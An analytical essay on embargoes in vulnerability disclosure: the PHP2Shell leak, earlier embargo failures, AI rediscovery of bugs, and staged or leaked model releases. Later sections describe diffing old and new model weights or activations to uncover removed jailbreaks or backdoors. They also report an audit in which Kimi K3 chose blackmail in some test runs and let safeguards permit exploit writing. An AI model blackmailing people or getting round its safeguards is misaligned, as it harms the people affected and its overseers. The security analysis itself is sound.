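Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, explained the decision in a LinkedIn post that Barnes summarises. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the same flaw using its own tools and a frontier AI model given a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. It received the full details the next day and helped test the fixes. By the night of Tuesday 20 October, Lorenc says, several other security vendors in the group had confirmed seeing exploits in the wild. After a video call with other researchers, he decided to publish the builds for anyone to use, and says he told the group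 immediately.

Lorenc gave three reasons: Chainguard had needed very little effort to find the flaw and build an exploit, a lot of information was already public, and there was evidence of active exploitation. He argued that disclosure guidelines allow early release once such evidence exists.

The overnight discovery is his best argument, although it was not completely independent. Chainguard knew there was something to find in PHP, which greatly narrowed the search. But petecooper's post gave everyone else the same hint four days later. From then on, a well-equipped attacker might have been able to work out the embargoed secret overnight.

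Adermann, who wrote the Foundation's statement, rejected Lorenc's account of the evidence. "There were no confirmed exploits," he replied, adding that vendors on the group's Slack channel had reported only probing and attempts to exploit the flaws. He also said that the group had repeatedly reviewed the embargo as new information came in, and that Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team. Barnes points out that neither man says exactly who heard about the decision, or when.

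The Foundation's main objection was that attackers could study the fix in Chainguard's compiled builds while most PHP users were still waiting for theirs. Barnes sided with the Foundation, arguing that somebody is always probing, so an embargo that ends whenever probing starts has little effect.

Lorenc and Adermann may partly have meant different things by "exploits in the wild". Some people use the phrase when attackers are trying out exploit code, and others only when the code works. In the second sense, the public record supports Adermann, since the Foundation had found no functional exploit by the time of the release.

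Lorenc's case for an earlier release is stronger if he bases it on the leak instead. The PHP team had reserved the right to publish sooner if details of either flaw became public, and Calif's video arguably met that condition. But the decision was the team's to make, and it knew which vendors still had no fix ready. Chainguard could protect its own users six hours sooner, while users of vendors that had kept to the schedule were still unprotected.

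It is unclear whether the early builds helped any attacker. GreyNoise's sensors first picked up related activity 55 minutes after Chainguard published, but it came from a tool labelled as a scanner, and another firm had recorded an attempt almost ten hours before the builds appeared.

### Probing and successful attacks

Most of the early evidence comes from honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers send. Some are designed so that no attack can succeed, and these can only provide evidence of attempted attacks.

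*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt on 17 October, four days before the release. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws on their own. Chainguard's experience the night before makes independent discovery believable. Either way, at least one outsider probably knew about a flaw before the public leak.

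The next recorded attempt followed that leak. The security firm OffSeq received a request shaped like an exploit at 21:57 UTC on 20 October, about seven hours after the CVE numbers began to spread. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) notes that the firm's decoys could not be exploited.

After the release, attack attempts reached the millions by 22 October, according to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026). GreyNoise alone counted 209,276 between 21 and 28 October. These totals show strong interest from attackers but give little indication of how often they succeeded.

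Successes were much rarer, and they came later:

- **Decoys built to be vulnerable.** By 26 October, Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 attacks that gave the attacker control of a decoy. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* adds Karimi's own caution that the decoys used a deliberately favourable setup. GreyNoise saw its first success on 28 October.
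- **Real victims.** The security company Dream reported that a suspected Chinese group had broken into firewalls, some of which run PHP internally. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) counts 25 servers and describes the exploit as AI-assisted, while Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counts 24 firewalls. Two of the machines belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government, according to Arghire (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls*.

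Kfir Fleischer of Dream told Greig (2026) that the attackers had to combine the PHP flaw with a separate Linux flaw to gain full control of the firewalls (*Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*).

Some early reports of victims proved unreliable. On 23 October, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell. Two days later it withdrew the statement because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in.

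There were no mass break-ins in the first week. When asked whether attackers could exploit the flaws reliably and indiscriminately, watchTowr's Jake Knott gave "a firm 'No'" for the time being. That may change, because the attack is difficult but possible. The security firm Trail of Bits says it has an unpublished exploit that works on ordinary server configurations under load. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted.

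### What the secret period achieved

Whittaker thinks the embargo largely held and probably prevented a number of break-ins. That is a fair judgement even though the secret leaked, because it lasted 70 of the planned 72 days, and by then the fix was written and mostly needed packaging. If Calif had published on 11 August, attackers could have started work while the PHP team was still deciding what to do. Public pressure might have hurried the team, but a change to 390 files would still have taken weeks.

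The embargo only partly explains the quiet first week. Whittaker also says that defenders were lucky, because the flaws were hard to exploit. If they had been easier to exploit, attackers could have done a lot of damage in the 23 hours between the leak and the release.

The finished fix and the vendors' head start helped only where somebody could update the server. Large hosts were in the best position because they could install the fix on their own machines and protect customers who had never heard of PHP2Shell. Administrators who ran their own servers had more to do. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that they spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version, and how to tell that it had installed.

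The official releases covered only PHP 8.2 and later, which left many servers without an official fix. Greig cites an analysis by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or about 15%, showed versions that the project no longer supports. Only 85,000, under 2%, showed the newest versions available before the fix. These machines may not all have been vulnerable, but the figures suggest that few administrators were updating promptly even before the emergency. Researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

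The firewall attacks fit this pattern. *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the targets appear to have been firewalls running an outdated operating system. The owners may not have known that their firewalls contained PHP.

Administrators could protect a site without updating PHP by blocking form uploads at the web server, if the site didn't need them, or by taking the site offline. Both measures still depended on an administrator hearing the news and wanting to act on it.

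The embargo gave unmaintained servers only ten weeks in which few attackers knew how to break into them. A similar delay would help a local copy of an open-weight model with a hidden backdoor about as much. If the flaw is a jailbreak, the delay would help even less, since people who misuse local copies hardly need jailbreaks.

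## Earlier embargo leaks and simultaneous discovery by AI

The PHP secret came out because people who knew about it talked, mostly by accident. An embargo can also fail when every member keeps quiet, because an outsider may work out the flaw from a fix that developers put in public code early, or may find the flaw independently. Keeping the group small makes a leak by a member less likely, but it doesn't prevent outsiders from discovering the flaw in these ways.

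### Four embargoes from 2017 to 2025

| | Who knew | Length of the secret | How it got out | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KRACK, 2017 | Wi-Fi vendors, then many more through a US coordination centre | About three months | OpenBSD released its fix 47 days early, apparently unnoticed | None |
| Meltdown and Spectre, 2018 | Chip makers and large software and cloud companies | 216 of 222 planned days | Outsiders inferred it from public Linux changes | No confirmed attacks, but some hurried updates made machines restart |
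| CUPS, 2024 | Printing developers, Linux distributions, the same coordination centre | About three weeks of a planned month | Someone posted the private report online | Little beyond scanning |
| SharePoint, 2025 | Microsoft, a contest organiser, Microsoft's security partners | 53 days | Unknown | Hundreds of compromised systems |

KRACK was a weakness in WPA2, the encryption that protected most Wi-Fi networks. Mathy Vanhoef, who found it, told the operating system project OpenBSD in July 2017 and suggested a patch. OpenBSD's leader, Theo de Raadt, objected to holding back a finished patch for weeks, so Vanhoef let the project release it without explaining the flaw it fixed. OpenBSD did so on 30 August. Meanwhile, the coordination centre, CERT/CC, was warning many more vendors, and publication of the flaw slipped to 16 October. There is no sign that anyone spotted the fix during those 47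 days. Vanhoef still came to regret the decision, because someone could have recognised the fix, and said he would give OpenBSD less advance notice of future flaws.

Outsiders were more alert with Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in processor designs that let programs read memory they should not have had access to. Google told the chip makers on 1 June 2017, with publication planned for 9 January 2018. To block Meltdown, Linux developers had to separate the kernel's memory from that of ordinary programs, and they did this publicly under the description of general hardening. The change slowed machines down, yet the developers rushed it in around the new year, which was odd for general hardening. Then an AMD engineer publicly asked to exempt AMD's chips because they did not allow speculative access to protected memory, which came close to describing the flaw. The press had the story by 2 January,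 a researcher in Amsterdam demonstrated a working attack the next day, and the companies published six days early.

Other research groups independently found Meltdown and Spectre during 2017, so rediscovery within months is not new. The groups drew on the same public research, much as people who use the same AI model start from the same knowledge.

In September 2024 Simone Margaritelli reported several flaws in CUPS, the printing system on most Linux machines. Combined, they let an attacker set up a fake printer and run commands when someone printed to it. On 23 September Margaritelli announced on X that a severe flaw affected all Linux systems, without naming the software. Three days later a copy of the report, including the exploit, appeared online. Margaritelli said this version had existed only on CERT/CC's private platform for sharing reports. Margaritelli then published everything that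 day, about ten days early, when some distributions had fixes ready and others needed several more days. The flaws did little damage, probably because the attack needed someone to print to the fake printer.

At a hacking contest in May 2025, a researcher broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, and the organiser passed the details to Microsoft. Microsoft gives selected security firms early notice of flaws so that they can prepare ways to detect attacks. The contest organiser later said these firms received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft dated the first attack attempts to 7 July, one day before it released its patch. The patch was incomplete, and from about 18 July attackers broke into hundreds of servers using variants that got around it.

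Microsoft examined whether a partner had leaked the details. In August 2025 it stopped sending exploit code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. The timing of the attacks is suspicious but does not prove a leak. Attackers could have developed the later variants by studying the 8 July patch, but that cannot explain an attempt on 7 July. They might also have found the original flaw on their own. Microsoft had dealt with a leak before, in 2012, when it expelled a Chinese firm from the same programme for passing on confidential information.

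These cases don't show how often embargoes fail, because embargoes that hold, such as those for the 139 reports in Openwall's log, attract little notice. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because an embargo can look successful even if a careful attacker learned of the vulnerability and exploited it undetected. The amount of harm is also a poor measure of how badly an embargo failed, because it depends on how easily attackers can reach their targets. An attacker could reach many SharePoint servers over the internet, while a KRACK attacker had to be within radio range of the victim.

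### How often people find the same flaw

The best estimates of rediscovery from before AI tools are fairly low, but they may understate the risk during a short embargo. The Belfer Center's study found that 12.7% of the flaws in its data were rediscovered, with rates of 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android. For those two products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. If those were spread evenly over the month, the chance of rediscovery in a 10-day embargo would be about 2% for Chrome and 4% for Android. RAND's estimate, which *SoK* also cites, implied less than 0.2% for the same period. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because RAND looked at flaws that people were keeping secret, whereas many people hunt for bugs in Chrome and Android.

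Since then, maintainers have reported much more duplication:

- **Samba**, which lets Linux and Windows machines share files, sees "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs reported more than once. Douglas Bagnall, a developer, gave this estimate in reply to Stanley.
- **The Linux kernel** has received as many as three reports of one issue within two days, according to Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*. Greg KH (2026) also saw duplicates arrive in the few days it takes to merge a fix.
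- **Red Hat** has had several independent groups report the same issue during an embargo, as Clemens Lang of its cryptography team told Stanley.

Samba's figure is the only one here that resembles a rate, and it is a rough impression from one project. It is close to the 32% threshold in the earlier worked example. Above that threshold, an embargo was better than silence for ordinary software, but not yet for local copies of a model.

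Duplicate reports are an imperfect measure of the danger. Attackers do not file reports, so maintainers may be undercounting the people who know about a flaw. But some duplicates arrive after secrecy has stopped mattering. Tom's Hardware describes kernel maintainers directing bug reporters to fixes merged weeks earlier.

Flaws can also wait so long in a finder's queue that somebody else fixes them first. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In one case, according to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

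Rediscovery looks harder in controlled experiments than it does on the mailing lists. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether other models could find six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview when given the exact file containing each one. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Those models are no longer the best available, but the result is evidence against the idea that anyone with a chatbot can immediately repeat a frontier model's discoveries.

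Even the same model does not reliably report the same findings each time it scans the same code. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had models scan the same JavaScript code five times with the same prompt. Of the 158 findings that matched one from Snyk's conventional scanner, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the models' 161 other findings, only 22 appeared in all five runs, and 80 appeared in just one. Some of these other findings were probably false alarms, which would make them less likely to recur.

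Even when scans have poor repeatability, they can produce many duplicate discoveries if enough people run them. Suppose one scan has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw. If ten people each run one scan independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tested whether models below the frontier could find flaws that AI had already discovered, supports this reasoning. Repeated scans found more of the flaws, and splitting the same number of scans among different models found still more, because the models missed different flaws. An attacker with a weaker model can therefore compensate by running more scans.

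### Should anyone embargo a flaw found with AI?

On 28 April 2026 Stanley asked the public oss-security list whether there was still any point in handling a flaw in secret if a language model had found it. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find the same flaw, and to abandon secrecy in such cases.

Stanley also worried that a researcher or maintainer who discusses a secret flaw with a chatbot could expose it to the next model, since AI companies may train their models on what users type. This turned out to be less pressing. Greg Dahlman pointed out that a 14-day embargo is far shorter than the time it takes to train a model. Stanley's colleagues estimated that new data takes about six months to reach the public models, while OpenStack's maximum embargo is 90 days.

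Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, replied to Stanley that embargoes "now play against security", because users stay exposed while maintainers wait. Tarreau had already changed his own practice, and now removes unnecessary details from the description of a fix, then merges and releases the fix. He thinks a determined attacker could run a small model several times and get as far as somebody with a large one.

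Jacob Bachmeyer described the drawbacks of an embargo more explicitly. Working in secret takes time, so an embargo may delay the patch as well as the announcement. If the maintainers cannot know who else has used the same tool, they are accepting that delay for secrecy they may not have. A participant posting as ROI AI objected in Stanley's thread that publishing reports would help attackers and put maintainers under more pressure. ROI AI had reported about a dozen flaws to one project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer gave more weight to the maintainers' experience, which seems right, although duplicates at one busy project cannot show how common duplicates are elsewhere.

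The maintainers also have practical reasons to work in public. Stanley reported that trying to handle so many reports privately was causing accidental embargo breaks before fixes were ready. A public report can also bring in help from outside the small security team, though public reports create triage work too. In *Brace for Upgrades*, Špaček, Lexis and colleagues (2026) spoke for several makers of the software that looks up internet addresses, and said that fewer than 10% of the reports sent to one project, BIND, were valid. Their slides list the risk of rediscovery and "Embargos not upheld".

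Bagnall raised the best objection to giving up coordination, which is that AI also makes it easier to turn a patch into an exploit, so it matters more than before that everyone receives the patch at the same time. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) covers a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, who wants faster patching and releases because AI agents can build exploits from public clues. OpenBSD's quiet patch went unnoticed for 47 days, but somebody might spot a similar patch sooner now by having an agent check every new commit for signs of a security fix.

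Rediscovery by AI makes the weeks before a fix exists less safe, and faster exploit-writing with AI makes the hours after its release more dangerous. A project could address both by fixing a flaw as quickly as possible, then using a short embargo to get packages ready everywhere. Bagnall added that the right balance depends on how people install updates. Some engineers seem to spend all their time planning OpenStack upgrades, while their workstations update small programs automatically.

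The kernel developers settled on a slightly softer rule than Torvalds first proposed. On 6 May Torvalds argued that a bug found with ordinary AI tools "IS NOT SECRET" and belongs on a public list. Tarreau thought this "only 99.9% true", because a skilled and lucky user might find something that others would miss. In the Linux kernel documentation, the developers tell reporters to treat such bugs as public but ask them not to post the code that triggers the bug. This withholds a little of what an attacker needs while letting anyone help fix the bug.

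Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, went further in June. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argued that maintainers used to owe outside researchers a prompt reply because researchers offered rare insight and kept it confidential. Anyone can now get similar findings from a model, so sorting real flaws from false ones has become the hard part.

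Valsorda also notes that attackers probably have the same sorting problem. Finding a flaw with AI is only the start of an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. More rediscovery had not yet led to an obvious rise in attacks on these flaws.

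So far the large AI companies have kept embargoes but shortened some. From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days for others, instead of 90. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cites a rising rate of rediscovery but gives no figure. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI's plan lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

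A shorter deadline helps only if maintainers can meet it. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, and maintainers had patched 629 of them, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Many of the reports were recent, so the share will probably rise. But unless it rises quickly, a strict 30-day limit would make many flaws public before a fix exists. Anthropic will allow more time for software that is hard to update.

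### Copy Fail

When Stanley's thread was a day old, a kernel flaw called Copy Fail became public, and people began to argue about who should warn the Linux distributions. The flaw let any ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it. A researcher at the security company Theori suspected a weakness in how the kernel's encryption code handled files in memory, and the company's AI tool, Xint Code, found the flaw after about an hour of scanning. A 732-byte script exploited it on every distribution the company tested.

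According to Im (2026), in *Copy Fail*, Xint reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March, the developers merged a fix on 1 April, and Xint published the flaw and the exploit on 29 April. The finders' website, Copy Fail, says that Xint held back the exploit for a month "while distros prepared patches".

However, nobody seems to have given the distributions a clear warning. The kernel developers had published the fix without explaining how serious the flaw was. On 25 April they rated its severity 7.8 out of 10, but they scored 168 flaws that day, all between 7.1 and 9.8 (Solar Designer, 2026, *CVE-2026-31431*). Distributions therefore had no obvious reason to pick this one out. By 30 April most distributions released since 2017 were still affected, and there were reports of attacks (UCLA, 2026).

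Sam James, a developer at the Gentoo distribution, was angry because the kernel team had known. *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (James, 2026) cites Xint's statement that it had sent the team a fully working exploit with its first report. A 27 March message on a public kernel list had also mentioned "page-cache exposure", a strong hint for anyone who read it.

In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, Greg KH (2026) replied that the security team's job is to fix bugs and get the fixes into public releases, and that it does not coordinate anything else. He did not want reporters to contact linux-distros, and suggested that the distributions in trouble were those that do not follow the kernel's stable releases. This position is consistent, and distributions that took every stable update would have had the fix. But many distributions maintain older kernels and choose which fixes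 to copy into them, so they needed to know that this one was urgent.

Solar Designer suggested a reasonable compromise, in which distributions would get a direct warning about a week before publication when the kernel team knows a flaw will be serious. Xint could have sent that warning itself, although the instructions from both groups discourage it. Qualys had said in March that it would stop involving linux-distros in kernel flaws because the two groups' rules were too hard to reconcile. It had reversed that decision by July, when it told the list about RefluXFS.

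Copy Fail was mainly a failure to use the secret period. A fix had been finished for four weeks, but the people who needed it did not know why it mattered. The same could happen if a model developer quietly published corrected weights. A hosted provider might reasonably delay switching for months, because it would have to test the new version and would see no particular reason to hurry.

### The same problems for model flaws

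A leak by a member could do damage faster with a model than with PHP. PHP2Shell was hard to exploit even after the details came out, whereas a jailbreak may be text that anyone can paste into a chat window. If one hosted provider leaked the jailbreak, people could try it on all the others within minutes. Providers can respond quickly with a filter, so preparing one early may be worthwhile even if the corrected weights are months away.

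Changed weights reveal less than changed lines of code. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones may show that the developer altered only certain parts of the model, but not what those parts do.

Comparing how the two versions behave reveals more. An attacker could have an AI model write thousands of prompts about hacking, weapons and other sensitive subjects, run them through both versions, and look for prompts that only the old one answers. This could expose a blocked jailbreak or a removed capability. It is much less likely to expose a backdoor, because the versions might differ only when the prompt contains a trigger that the attacker has no reason to try.

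Another method is to compare the models' activations, the numbers a model calculates as it processes text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied models before and after further training on a narrow subject. They gave both versions the same unrelated text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. When they added the average difference back into the model's activations, the model wrote text resembling the extra training material. An AI agent given this information was much better at identifying the subject than one that could only chat with the models.

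Minder and colleagues did not test security fixes, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on one. But their work suggests that a small, urgent repair might be the easiest kind to decode. Mixing ordinary training data into the extra training largely removed the traces. A developer could disguise a fix the same way, or hide it in a larger update, as kernel developers hide security patches among routine ones. But a larger update takes longer to prepare, and hosted copies would keep the flaw in the meantime.

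Someone who wants to misuse a model can keep the old version. Comparing it with the updated version mainly helps them attack other people's copies, such as those of providers that have not updated yet, or different models with the same weakness.

The risk of independent rediscovery varies a lot between flaws. Ordinary users can stumble on unsafe advice, and anyone with a local copy can search for jailbreaks automatically without the developer noticing. A long embargo on either would be hard to justify. A backdoor with an arbitrary trigger is much harder to find by chance, so a developer could probably keep it secret for the months that retraining takes. The person who planted it could still use it, so the developer would need to privately warn at least the hosting providers before the new weights were ready.

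## What staged releases and leaked early copies show

Staged release lets some outsiders try a model while the developer can still fix every copy. In the best-documented cases, though, developers mostly used that time to study the model and prepare for launch. No public evidence shows that any of them changed the weights because of what outsiders found.

### GPT-2 over nine months

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes by February 2019 and released them from smallest to largest: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. In May it also published sample text from all four, so that others could train software to recognise it. OpenAI let a few research groups study the larger versions before their public release.

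OpenAI reported the findings that November. Researchers at Cornell found that people gave text from the largest version of GPT-2 a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the next size down. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremist groups could train GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's text. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it later told a US government consultation that this had given it the confidence to publish the full model (OpenAI, 2024).

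OpenAI used these findings to help decide whether to publish, not to repair the model. Staged release would also have been a poor way to deliver repairs, because OpenAI couldn't recall a smaller version once it was out. Releasing models in order of size mainly protects against flaws that worsen with size, because the developer can see the trend and hold back the next model.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, the two Brown students published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. They estimated that training it would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. OpenAI withheld its own model for about ten more weeks, while anyone could download a close substitute.

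Replication undermines a staged release only for some flaws. If the worry is that people will mass-produce fake news, a replica is nearly as bad as the original. But if OpenAI's weights had contained a backdoor, the students' weights would not have shared it, so OpenAI could still have removed it before publishing.

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 only through an API and never published the weights. It wanted revenue and the ability to restrict access if people found harmful uses. OpenAI says this later allowed it and Microsoft to cut off state-backed hackers using its models, which would have been impossible if the hackers had been running local copies.

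### gpt-oss and a delay for safety tests

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the gpt-oss models for further safety tests in July 2025, shortly before their planned release. Lin and Wu (2025) report in *OpenAI delays open-weight model as Chinese rivals close in* that he gave as his reason that nobody can retract weights after release. He did not set a new date, and the models came out on 5 August, a little over three weeks later.

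There was no public API stage. OpenAI simulated an attacker by training the larger model further on dangerous biology and hacking, and concluded that the resulting model stayed below its "High" danger threshold. It asked two testing organisations, METR and SecureBio, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method, which they did from a draft of the study and unpublished details of the experiments.

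According to the models' documentation, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, OpenAI added training data on laboratory troubleshooting and replaced an outdated virology test. These changes improved the evidence for releasing the model. The documentation does not mention any resulting change to the weights, which is consistent with tests that found no reason for one.

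OpenAI wanted gpt-oss to work everywhere on the first day, so before launch it also worked with hosted providers, such as Microsoft's Azure and Together AI, and with the makers of vLLM, Ollama and other programs for running models. These are largely the groups that would need early warning of a serious flaw, so a developer that has prepared a launch this way already has most of the contacts for a private disclosure list.

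### Kimi K3 over eleven days

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 through its own apps and API. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to release the weights by 27 July and said it was working with hosted providers and open-source maintainers on a reliable rollout. Until then, outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026).

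Moonshot already knew of one flaw in K3 that could matter in ordinary use. The model was sometimes too proactive and might make unexpected decisions for users when their intentions were unclear. Moonshot advised users to give it stricter instructions. A software advisory might include a similar workaround, but Moonshot offered this one while it still controlled the weights.

On 23 July two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of K3's hacking abilities, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It covers two main tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines,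 with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The exact ExploitBench scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
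| Average steps reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits and attack the network when the testers told it to.

K3's lower scores may understate its appeal to attackers. Moonshot could have found the results reassuring, because K3 was well behind the best closed models and four closed models that were already public had completed the network attack. But UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with their safeguards switched off, while the public versions have them on. An attacker who chose a closed model over K3 would have to get past those safeguards.

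K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. If that rate is typical, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. But one success is too few to estimate the rate well. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberately planted attack path. The testers also ran fewer tests than usual because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

### What Moonshot changed before publishing

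The assessment came out four days before the weights were due on 27 July. On 25 July, Hugging Face's release page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), showed a countdown to that date and 230 people waiting. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot released the weights on schedule. That day, seven providers were offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models.

There is no public evidence that Moonshot strengthened K3's safeguards in those four days. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, has no safety section and mentions neither the assessment nor the launch announcement's warning about proactiveness. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions tests of coding, reasoning and other abilities, but no safety tests. The clearest change in the card is that users can choose lower settings for how much the model reasons before answering, which Moonshot had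 promised at launch.

Moonshot most likely released the model largely unchanged, since UK AISI and CAISI updated their assessment on 12 August and still reported that the safeguards allowed exploit development. Moonshot could have quietly changed the model after 16 July, and outsiders could not have detected this by comparing files because they did not have the weights from that date.

Moonshot's hosted version may also have looked safer than the weights. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's service with the published weights running at Together AI. Moonshot's service put a filter in front of the model and returned empty answers to 93.1% of the harmless questions in one biology set. The published weights do not include that filter. In a scenario where K3 could use blackmail, it did so in 4% of runs on Moonshot's service and 22% to 26% of runs at Together.

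The filter may not be the main reason for that gap, because Agarwal ran the Together version with its reasoning switched off. The audit is also one person's work, from August, and Moonshot had not replied when it was published. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, warn more generally that a hosted interface can hide content filters and give users a distorted idea of the underlying model. A developer that tests only its filtered service can miss flaws that anyone running the weights directly could find.

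Testers with their own copy could do more. The security company Irregular ran its own copy of K3, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as the first open-weight model the company had seen solve one of its multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model, open-weight or closed, had solved one.

### LLaMA, Miqu and Llama 3.1

Sharing weights with outsiders before release makes for better testing, but the weights can leak. At least three well-known models have escaped early.

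Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. A week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not stop the weights from spreading. Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had released software that ran LLaMA on a laptop, and a Stanford team had trained the smallest version to follow instructions. Two US senators later asked Meta how it had assessed the risks of the release.

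In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model named Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was one of the company's old models and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify a copy's source. A watermark may deter future leaks, but it cannot undo one. Mistral left the upload in place, and Mensch suggested that the uploader might credit the company. Other users soon converted the file into a form they could train further.

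The third leak did little harm. On 22 July 2024, a copy of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, appeared on 4chan one day before Meta published it. Few people could have used the head start. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running the model, even at reduced precision, takes at least eight high-end AI chips, which together cost about $200,000.

### Why leaked weights are worse than a leaked bug report

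PHP's developers could respond to the leak by releasing their fix a day early, and the leaked details became less useful to attackers as administrators installed it. A leaked model, by contrast, is the unfixed product itself. Its developer can finish the planned safety training and publish a better version sooner, but that helps only people who want the improved model, and anyone with the leaked copy can keep using it. The developer also loses the option of cancelling the release, which may have been the best response to a very dangerous capability.

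Attackers can also compare the leaked, unfixed copy with the published version, which could reveal a weakness that other companies' models still have.

A leak does more damage the more the developer was going to change before release. Meta was about to publish the leaked version of Llama 3.1, so the leak only made it available about a day early. The LLaMA leak was more serious because Meta had not planned to release the weights to everyone. The worst case would be a leak right after testers find something alarming, before the developer can remove it. Developers that use a staged release to fix problems therefore have more to lose from a leak than those that planned no changes.

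Time reduces the damage from some flaws. Miqu soon became outdated, and few people would now choose it to write malware. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that, before K3 came out, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months in hacking ability. If that gap persists, a leaked frontier model would give attackers its hacking abilities roughly four to seven months before they could legally download a model with similar ones. A leaked model that can help someone make a biological weapon would stay dangerous for longer, because its instructions would be just as useful after newer models came out.

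### Forms of access short of release

Developers can give testers a good deal of access to a model without giving them its weights. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a company running an API can monitor use, limit how much each person uses the model, and block anyone at any time. Other forms of access differ in what testers can find and in how much of this control the developer keeps.

| Access | Who holds the weights | What testers can look for | Who gets a later fix |
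|---|---|---|---|
| API with the usual filters | Developer | Flaws that get past the filters | Everyone |
| API with the filters off | Developer | Flaws in the model itself | Everyone |
| Further training on the developer's servers | Developer | Also, whether retraining undoes the safeguards | Everyone |
| Weights sent to selected testers or hosts | Developer and recipients | Nearly anything | Everyone, if recipients cooperate and nothing leaks |
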